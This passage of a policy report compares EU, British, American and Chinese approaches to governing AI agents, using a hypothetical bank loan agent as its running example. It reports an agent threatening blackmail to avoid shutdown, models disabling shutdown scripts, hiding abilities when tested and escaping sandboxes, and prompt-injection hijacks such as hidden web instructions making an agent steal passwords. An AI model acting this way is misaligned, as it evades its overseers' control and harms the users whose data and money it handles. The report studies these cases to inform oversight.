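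| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules on bans and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

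The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. The Commission also wanted to cut companies' compliance costs, so industrial policy helped set the timetable of a safety law. The delay had a practical justification, because a company can hardly prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. But the postponed rules would do the most for people whose applications an agent accepts or rejects, and the use of agents will spread widely during the 16-month delay.

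The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's May draft gave that date as 2 August 2026. Agents may benefit less from this exemption than other software because their providers often replace the underlying model, although it is unclear whether a new model always counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

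### The loan agent under the AI Act

The bank's loan agent is an AI system, but none of the bans would cover an ordinary version of it. A version that marked applicants down for unrelated social behaviour might count as social scoring, and one that steered desperate people towards ruinous loans might count as exploiting their vulnerability.

It is almost certainly high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The European Commission justifies this by pointing out that credit assessments often determine access to essential services and can discriminate. Under the draft guidelines, fairly small changes to the agent would alter the result:

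| Version of the loan agent | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assesses applicants and sets their interest rates | Yes | It combines credit assessment with pricing |
| Recommends a decision that an employee then makes | Yes | Human involvement does not change the purpose |
| Only sets rates, using another system's assessment | No | Annex III does not cover credit pricing alone |
| Assesses only companies | No | The rule protects natural persons |
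| Lends only for holidays | No | Such loans are not an essential service |
| Lends for holidays and homes | Yes | One essential use is enough |
| Only checks payslips for forgery | No | The Act exempts fraud detection |

The pricing exception is the hardest to defend, because an applicant who is offered an unaffordable rate is in much the same position as one who is refused. It doesn't help this bank, because its agent decides whether to lend as well as what rate to charge. The bank also couldn't rely on the fraud exemption just because the agent looks for forged payslips, since fraud detection would have to be the agent's main purpose.

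The bank would probably be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a firm can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, even if it did not develop the underlying technology. As provider, the bank would have to manage risks throughout the agent's life, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the agent meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. In most cases, providers assess whether their systems meet the requirements without an outside inspector.

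As deployer, the bank would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent and tell applicants that it was using AI to decide on their loans. It would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights and send the results to the national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues note that only some deployers have to make this assessment, including those that use credit-scoring systems. A refused applicant could ask for a meaningful explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

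Most of these duties start in December 2027. Until then, the applicant has the right to know that the agent is not a person, and the EU's data protection law limits how the bank can use personal information. US lending law already entitles refused applicants to reasons, but the AI Act's delay means Europeans must wait for that right. The European rules will require more of the bank before it makes its first loan than US law does.

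### Do the existing categories suffice?

The Commission says its definitions of a system and a model cover agents. It calls its views preliminary and says the AI Office will consider new strategies if necessary. The office has also invited bids to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. They welcome the draft guidelines on general-purpose systems, which partly address an earlier worry that providers could escape the rules by describing their products carefully. But they think many of the duties that follow from classification suit software with a fixed task better than agents that adapt as they work.

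#### Performance and oversight

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and many tasks given to agents don't have one. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid must weigh fairness against efficiency and local priorities, and reasonable officials could disagree with any choice it made. They find robustness more promising, but the Act addresses it mainly through backup systems and fail-safes for technical faults. These measures do little about an agent that works as built but pursues its goal by unacceptable means. In a simulated company, for example, an Anthropic agent that learned of plans to shut it down threatened to reveal personal information unless the managers changed their minds.

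Credit is a partial exception. Gardhouse and colleagues give credit scoring as an example of a task that suits accuracy tests, since a lender can compare predictions with repayments. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an agent could have an excellent record on approved loans and still turn away thousands of creditworthy applicants.

The critics' best point is that deployers have much lighter duties than providers, even though they often choose which tools an agent can use and which accounts it can reach. Deployers' main duties are to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Providers must design systems so that people can oversee and stop them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear obligation on deployers to implement all the recommended oversight measures. Even a working stop button may be of limited use, because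 it cannot retrieve money the loan agent has already sent.

#### Misuse

Attackers can use their own agents to break into computers or hijack other people's agents. In one case described by Gardhouse and colleagues, hidden instructions on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act addresses misuse mainly through the developers of the most capable models and does less about it once an agent is in use. The Act's list of attacks that high-risk systems must resist includes corrupted training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not attacks that lead an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps to a harmful result.

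This gap may be narrower than the critics suggest. The Act also has a general requirement that high-risk systems resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their behaviour. Hiding instructions in a payslip to get a loan approved seems to fit that description well. The remaining difficulty is technical, and a new legal category for agents would not solve it.

#### Unequal access

People and companies that can afford good agents, and know how to use them, may pull ahead of others. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act addresses this mostly through non-binding measures, such as voluntary codes and provisions on accessibility. Small firms also get preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under official supervision. The finding seems correct, but it is a weaker criticism of the Act than the others, because a product safety law is poorly suited to making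 sure that everyone can afford the product. Education and public spending are more obvious remedies.

The Act does more to address unfair decisions, and would require a rights assessment for the loan agent. The bank must update that assessment when circumstances change, but critics worry that the update could come too late, because an agent's behaviour can shift without anyone noticing a change that would trigger a review.

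#### Who would enforce the rules

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise a model developer's own shopping agent, but a national authority would supervise the bank's loan agent, which runs on another company's model. An agent may also use a tool from a third company, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such suppliers often fall outside the Act's main categories.

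They also doubt that the authorities have enough staff. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, including lawyers and economists, and was aiming for 140. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people working on the AI Act, half of them in the safety unit. METR, a private organisation that mostly evaluates the dangers of frontier models acting as agents, had 30 employees for that task alone.

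Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical specialists:

| Employer | Approximate base salary for technical specialists |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some higher |

These figures come from official pay scales, job advertisements and salary websites, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The AI Office also does not have to run every test itself, because the Act assigns much of that work to developers. But it needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AI companies want to hire the same kind of people.

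The Commission has since added some expertise. When enforcement began in August 2026, it announced that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate would be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission acknowledged that enforcement would depend on member states giving their own authorities enough resources. Those resources matter to the loan applicant, who can complain to a national authority but cannot sue under the AI Act and would have to rely on other laws in court.

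### Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the first such body with state backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

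The institute's remit shifted, although Kyle said that its work "won't change" and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry. It was also to work more closely with defence and cybersecurity bodies, which eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

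In a written statement later that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore still covers agents that escape their operators' control, even without an attacker, but an agent that treats one ethnic group worse than another is largely outside its focus. When the US government renamed its own institute CAISI four months later, the institute's tasks similarly left out unfair treatment.

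Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected the institute's name change with Britain's refusal, the same week, to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. It described a turn towards American-style innovation with few rules and reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech and the risks of AI. The claim about risks went too far, given Kyle's statement about the models themselves. In 2026 the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page still listed the institute's mission as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

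In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more concerned about the military. It took the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier models in defence. It argued that these models have security weaknesses, so relying on them for defence could endanger the country. This is a serious objection to military agents, because an enemy could hijack them. But an institute that works closely with the armed forces is also well placed to find such weaknesses before an enemy does, provided it can report them frankly.

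Growth was part of the British case too. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. According to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Parliament that the prosperity that ministers hoped to gain from AI depended on dealing with its risks.

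The institute gained no power to approve products or take them off the market when it was renamed. But it pays better than the AI Office and has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues could not establish how the AI Office would get the computing power for its own tests. The British institute is therefore probably better equipped to discover that a bank's model is easy to hijack, but it cannot order the bank to stop using the model. An applicant unfairly refused by the loan agent would have to turn to financial regulators or equality law.

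## How Chinese authorities classify agents

Chinese officials treat AI agents mainly as an industry to build, provided that people and the state keep control of them. On 8 May 2026 three Chinese agencies published a national policy devoted to agents, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Its contents emphasise growth more than regulation, although its title puts regulation first. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not define agents, and the main American text on them is a standards programme from one unit of the Commerce Department. Since the summer of 2026 Chinese officials have also spoken of loss of control as something that already happens.

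### Three agencies, one document

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC), its economic planning commission (the NDRC) and its industry ministry (the MIIT) wrote the country's policy on agents. In the regulator's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official called the policy a concrete measure for carrying out "AI+", the Chinese cabinet's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The official said that agents had made work and life much easier, but that their autonomy and extensive permissions brought privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control".

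The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 numbered items. Nineteen describe uses that the government wants to encourage, from farming to the courts, and nine deal with technology, standards and business support. The other ten cover security and regulation. These counts give a fair idea of the policy's emphasis, though they are crude because some of the technology items also call for tools to detect and block misbehaving agents.

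Most of the other signs also point to industrial policy. The three agencies promise indicators to measure the development of agents, and the "AI+" programme has adoption targets. The CAC is listed first and answered the press's questions, but it shares responsibility with two bodies whose main task is promoting growth. In Washington, by contrast, the Commerce Department and the security agencies wrote separate texts with separate measures of success. Joint authorship probably makes it harder for the CAC to restrict agents without the economic ministries' consent, and for those ministries to promote agents without accepting the CAC's conditions.

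The security items are broad because the Chinese text uses *anquan*, which means both security and safety. The agencies include poisoned data and hijacked software, which an American cyber official would recognise as security problems, but also addiction among children and emotional dependence among the elderly. They also want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", so an agent that spread political views the party dislikes would be an *anquan* problem even if it worked perfectly and nobody had hacked it.

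### What counts as an agent

The Implementation Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Unlike CAISI's description, this definition does not require a generative model or lasting changes outside the system. The policy also covers "embodied agents", such as robots that clean hotels or help care for the elderly.

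It is unclear how much autonomy a system needs, or how capable it must be in each of the five respects. This matters more in a binding rule than in a policy paper, where nobody's liability depends on the answer. On 6 November, the MIIT used this wording in a binding notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. According to ITHome's *MIIT Strengthens Network-Access Management of Agent Devices*, manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device as part of the checks that telecoms equipment undergoes before it may connect to a network. Phone makers therefore have to know whether their voice assistants count as agents.

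### Which decisions belong to the user

Item 6 of the Implementation Opinions divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Even when an agent acts alone, users keep the right to know and the final say, and the agent must stay within the scope of their authorisation.

The agencies did not assign any specific decisions to the three groups. Geopolitechs lists some that still need to be classified, including paying a bill, deleting files, emailing a customer and approving a loan. The classification could depend on the sum of money or on how easily the user can reverse the action. A final say is useful for a hotel booking that can be cancelled, but much less useful once an agent has sent money to a fraudster.

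Companies have started to interpret the rule. On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba issued a pact on agents (Lianhe Zaobao, *20 Bodies Including Huawei and Tencent Issue Self-Discipline Pact on AI Agents*, 2026). They promised users final control over important matters, whereas the government had called for users to have the final say over all autonomous actions. The narrower version is easier to build, since an agent that kept checking with its owner would save little work, but it lets the companies decide which matters are important.

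The decision rules also protect only users. When a bank runs a loan agent, the user is presumably the bank. The bank would have the right under item 6 to know what the agent did and to overrule it, but the applicant would not.

### The two tiers and the loan agent

Item 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have.

| | Sensitive sectors and key industries | Lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work |
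| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the limits | The CAC and its local offices, with the regulators of each sector | Mostly companies, platforms and industry bodies |
| Main controls | Filing with the authorities, testing, recalls | Self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules, self-regulation |

The agencies did not name the sensitive sectors. Elsewhere in the document they support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, a list that leaves out finance. Geopolitechs still expects agents that assess financial risk to face strict filing, testing and auditing. That seems right for the bank's loan agent, because credit decisions can greatly affect applicants and governments supervise banks closely.

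Item 21 of the same document calls for financial agents that are better at spotting risk in credit approval and predicting defaults. It encourages the use of agents to assess applicants but does not specify whether an agent may approve a loan without an employee. The authorities would decide that when they determine which uses to permit in the sector.

If Chinese officials use this power, their rules could be stricter than the European ones. A European bank may deploy a loan agent once it has met the AI Act's requirements, usually without an outside inspection. Chinese officials could ban autonomous lending, require tests before deployment or recall the agent, although a recall would not help people it had already refused. American lending law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation, and the AI Act eventually will, but the Implementation Opinions do not. A Chinese applicant would have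 to look for that right in other laws.

The lenient tier covers office work, but a hijacked office agent with access to a company's files can do a lot of damage. The danger depends on the agent's access as well as its sector, and item 11 covers access only if "potential impacts" is read to include it. Shopping agents are also hard to classify because they are part of daily life but spend money.

### Guidance without a start date

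The Implementation Opinions are a policy document, not a law or a regulation. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its English website, calls them "guidelines". The translated text has no commencement date or penalties. Its closing section covers only monitoring, later adjustments and coordination between agencies.

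Nothing in the policy's text supports the claim, made in some summaries, that it became enforceable on 15 July 2026. The claim probably arose because China's rules on human-like companion services took effect that month and commentators have discussed the two together. In *China's new AI rules*, for example, Zhao groups AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three regulatory developments of July 2026, although the agencies had issued the agent policy in May.

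The policy can still change what organisations do. A state-owned bank, for example, has good reason to follow guidance from three powerful agencies, whether or not a court would enforce it. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui thinks the policy is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms, which now have rules for piloting agents and introducing them more widely. He expects legislation on common problems to follow.

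Companies can also be liable under older laws. Mondaq's *Risk Prevention and Compliance Governance of AI Agents under the New Agent Rules* gives the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds. If it wrongly issues a refund, the company may face claims for breach of contract or penalties under data law for failing to set reasonable limits. If nobody can establish who authorised an action, the company may lose the dispute because it cannot prove its case.

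In July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agents that serve the public. Yi (2026) reports in *World's First Mandatory National Standard on Agent Safety Formally Launched* that the standard will give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and controlling their access to the market. The CAC oversees the project, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is one of the lead drafters. The standard would probably cover a loan agent that deals directly with applicants.

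### Loss of control in the three safety frameworks

Chinese officials wrote about AI escaping human control well before they had a policy on agents. The main record of this is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework covers AI in general and is a reference for regulators and companies, not a law. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the framework as evidence of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers think.

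TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from 2024, matched types of risk with technical and managerial remedies. In it, according to NDTV's *Explained*, the committee could not rule out that AI would in the distant future obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The framework listed many other risks, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places this one among indirect effects such as lost jobs and the electricity use of data centres. It describes the first version as closer to a declaration of principles.

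The 2025 version added to the scenario a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence before the AI gathers resources and power. More importantly, the committee made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. According to a later commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing actual incidents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company, but the last one closely resembles the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

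The 2026 framework puts this behaviour in a different category from the old scenario. TC260 lists it among the inherent flaws of models, next to false answers and weak safeguards, treating it as an engineering fault that a developer can test for. The committee still lists the broader fear of AI leaving human control among the indirect effects. It also gives agents their own class of risks, which covers misuse of identity and access, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may be unable to foresee the pace and direction of progress.

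An appendix sets out how to manage agents. OhmyNews' *China's Chilling Warning on AI Risk* compares its approach to a personnel system. An organisation gives each agent an identity and the least access it needs, requires human approval for high-risk operations, and withdraws the agent's credentials when retiring it. Under this advice, the bank would decide in advance which loans need an employee's signature. The advice is more practical than anything in the Implementation Opinions, where item 6 does not specify which decisions need human approval.

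The framework also covers national security. It counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. This probably has more to do with the trade dispute than with engineering, since a shortage of chips does not make a model misbehave. The framework also cites cases of models that resist shutdown, which worry American researchers too, so OhmyNews draws too neat a contrast when it takes the export control entry as a sign that China fears technology escaping the order of state and society while Americans fear it escaping humans.

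### Two officials, two kinds of danger

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five security challenges from AI. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists them as technical flaws, control of models, agents, misuse and the "technological hegemony" of other countries. Wang said that in recent incidents at several tech giants, advanced models had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them, and entered live systems.

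Wang was concerned about how much agents can access. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year, can run commands on a computer and open files across a network. An attacker who took over such an agent could turn it into what Wang called a covert accomplice. She also said that flaws in AI were holding back its use where tolerance for error is low. Apart from the complaints about hegemony, a safety engineer in any country could raise most of these points.

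State Security Minister Chen Yixin was more concerned with enemies. In the CAC's journal on 13 September, he listed six risks, which JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security* (2026) reproduces at length. The first was to political security, from hostile forces that use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict. The second was to computer networks, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase of automated hacking that put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

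The other risks Chen listed were espionage, foreign technology restrictions, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He discussed agents under espionage, writing that tools such as OpenClaw could let outsiders control a device remotely. Only the section on social governance is mainly about harm without an adversary, such as harm from biased algorithms or from automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.

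Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the article as a sign that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with rivals rather than a shared human problem, according to World Journal's *China's State Security Minister Warns*. Chen had reasons to stress American threats, both because of his job and because he was writing shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The article is good evidence of how the security ministry classifies AI, but Gao's conclusion is harder to extend to the whole government. In July, Xi had told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

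Chinese officials reject some Americans' proposal to slow AI development. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state newspapers described the idea as a plot to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". A day later, he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the Chinese government accepts that the danger exists but denies that China should slow down in response.

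### "Deploy first, govern along the way"

Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". TC260's 2026 framework similarly compares governance to a training partner running alongside the technology. The committee calls innovation the "first task" and wants regulators to allow for mistakes by testing new uses in controlled trials.

Agents spread before the policy existed. *AI Agents Speed into Use* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026), a Xinhua article on the CAC's website, cites survey data in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most of that growth must have come before May. The article presents privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as obstacles to wider deployment, much as NIST does. Even the new checks on phones have a commercial purpose.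 *MIIT to Strengthen Network-Access Management of Agent Devices* (Zhou, 2026) reports that an MIIT official expected the checks to increase trust in agents and device sales.

Geopolitechs also reports one reason many Chinese experts are comfortable with this order of events. They think American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can impose compute quotas, credit ceilings and shutdown mechanisms. The argument is strong for some harms, such as loan losses, because a cap on what the loan agent may pay out in a day limits the bank's losses however badly the model behaves. It is weaker for the cases in TC260's framework, because those models got around the restrictions meant to contain them, including shutdown.

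The best-known evidence of restraint is from 2023. Outlook India reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August. This shows that the Chinese government can hold back a popular technology when it wants to. But the CAC already had firm control over online content, and chatbots that discuss politics with the public fall within its oldest concern. The CAC did not make companies wait in the same way for rules on agents.

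The MIIT's November notice is more relevant because it requires approval before full release. Manufacturers that want to add an agent to phones already in use must submit a plan and later a report, and can offer the service formally only after the ministry has had experts assess it. The notice covers only agents that come with a device or through the manufacturer's updates. The mandatory standard would reach further, but it is still being drafted. According to CCTV News's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

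The slogan therefore describes office and consumer agents well. The Implementation Opinions reverse the order for sensitive sectors, where officials are supposed to decide which uses to allow before companies go ahead. How much this restrains companies depends on lists and tests that the policy leaves to later rules. For example, the document encourages Chinese banks to use agents in credit approval but does not yet specify which decisions employees must make.

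## Security guidance, technical standards and agent identity

Chinese officials have yet to list the decisions that an agent must leave to a person, and American and European laws contain few practical instructions on what a bank's loan agent may open, send or delete. Technical guidance is more specific. Cybersecurity agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend much the same controls as China's TC260: a separate identity for each agent, limited access, human approval for risky actions, and record-keeping. Governments differ more over who must follow this advice and who keeps the register of agents.

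### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or connect a product. Most standards are voluntary, but others can pressure or require developers to follow them. A bank can write a standard into its contract with an agent developer and sue if the agent doesn't meet it. A government can refuse to buy agents that don't comply. Auditors can certify products against the standard, and insurers may start asking for the certificate. Lawmakers can also refer to the standard in a statute.

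Under the EU's AI Act, if a high-risk system follows a European standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose another method but then has to prove that it works. Chinese law is more direct and bars companies from selling a product or providing a service that fails a mandatory national standard.

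In the United States, security guidance for agents is most likely to become mandatory through the rules for the government's own computer systems. Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls, to their systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the catalogue to five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Companies that run agents for the government would probably have to meet the adapted version too. But the work is slow. NIST published the concept in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, and its list of updates still showed no draft for agents in October.

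Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that NIST's guidance on agents will become a de facto standard, which is plausible, especially for government suppliers. It also claims that the initiative's launch in February turned the risk from agents into "a regulatory compliance obligation". That was premature, because NIST had asked questions about agents but had not yet issued a standard to comply with.

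### The five-country guidance

The fullest official advice on securing agents is probably *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies sort the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
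| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up badly | A customer service agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or obeys the wrong person | An agent whose job is to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
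| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents approve a payment between them, and the scattered logs do not show which one erred |

Many of the examples involve an attacker, but the agent that turns off updates does so without an attacker's involvement. The agencies also describe AI systems that misrepresent their own actions to avoid shutdown. The guidance therefore covers a fair amount of what would concern a safety regulator, even though cyber and intelligence agencies wrote it.

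They nevertheless want organisations to manage agents within existing cybersecurity practice rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. A bank, for example, already employs people who manage user accounts and watch for intruders. If a different team managed its agents, each team might see only part of an attack that began in the email system and ended in the AI agent that handles loans.

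The argument works well for access, because a bank can bar an account from the payment system whether a person or an agent is using it, but less well for judgement. A loan agent with the right permissions can still refuse a sound applicant, and no access check would detect the mistake. The agencies recommend monitoring agents for signs of bias, but only in passing. They also concede that controls designed for people don't always suit agents, and that weak testing methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

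The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the loan agent. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Yet they note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and some of their controls make sense only for riskier work. For high-stakes actions, for example, they recommend agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. Two of the six agencies are American, and the White House had promised two months earlier to promote agents. Since the guidance has no legal force, a bank that wants to lend through an agent will probably adopt the controls and ignore the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

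### One loan payment under the recommended controls

Suppose the bank's agent has approved an application for $20,000 and is about to send the money.

The payment system has to establish which agent is making the request. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo's NIST blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) describes how people often bypass this step by giving an agent their own password. The bank's records would then show that an employee had paid out the loan. The six agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and each organisation to keep a register of approved agents. The agent proves that it holds the right key, and the payment system refuses any agent that is not on the register. These checks identify the agent but do not establish whether its request is sensible, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity.

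The agent also needs a credential, or digital pass. Developers often give an agent a key that never expires because that is the quickest way to get it running. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A short-lived credential might instead allow one payment to one account within the next five minutes. The bank can also tie the credential to the agent's cryptographic key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

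Under the principle of least privilege, an agent might be allowed to read one applicant's file and pay out up to $25,000, but not to open other customers' files or raise its own limit. The agencies want systems to check permissions at every request, so that a permission ends when the reason for granting it no longer applies.

Lending suits this approach because the bank knows the steps in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that open-ended work is harder. They ask how to set the minimum access for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. They also raise the problem of an agent that combines data from several sources, since an employee may have permission to see each record separately but not what the agent can infer from all of them.

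Sending $20,000 is hard to undo, so the bank would probably require an employee's approval. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, after assessing how likely each action is to cause harm, how much harm it could cause, and how easily someone could reverse it. An unfair refusal could still go ahead without approval, because it does the bank little harm and the bank can always reconsider. To prevent this, the bank would have to count harm to applicants as well as to itself.

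Too many approval requests can defeat their purpose. An employee who has to approve 300 loans a day may start clicking through them, leaving a record of human consent with little judgement behind it. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the owner accepts one. One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance.

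A flight plan could also help against hijacking. If the bank fixes the plan before the agent opens the applicant's payslip, and separate software enforces it, instructions hidden in the payslip cannot add a new action such as emailing the file to a stranger. They could still change a refusal into an approval, because the plan has to allow both decisions.

The bank also has to log what the agent read, which tools it used, what it decided and on whose authority. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. A good log could help a refused applicant show that the agent had read the wrong bank statement. But agents produce long, repetitive records, and the agencies warn that meaningful information can be hard to find in them.

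Fisher and Galluzzo argue that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access have troubled security teams for decades, and that standards for dealing with them already exist. They attribute the continuing problems to pressure to show quick returns from AI.

### What the hijacking competition showed

Access controls limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking. In the Gray Swan competition, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked each of the 13 models at least once, which suggests how hard prevention is. The models acted as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI and Gray Swan analysed the data with the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier AI developers. The researchers also tested whether successful attacks worked on other models and tasks.

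NIST adds that resistance to hijacking did not consistently increase with a model's capability, so a bank can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack.

One success per model is a low bar, and it does not show how often an attack would work on a particular bank's agent. The design's strength is that people could adapt their attacks after failing, as criminals do, whereas developers can prepare for a fixed set of test attacks. The large number of attempts is also more realistic than it looks, because a lender with millions of applicants gives attackers many chances, and a fraudster who fails with one payslip can upload another.

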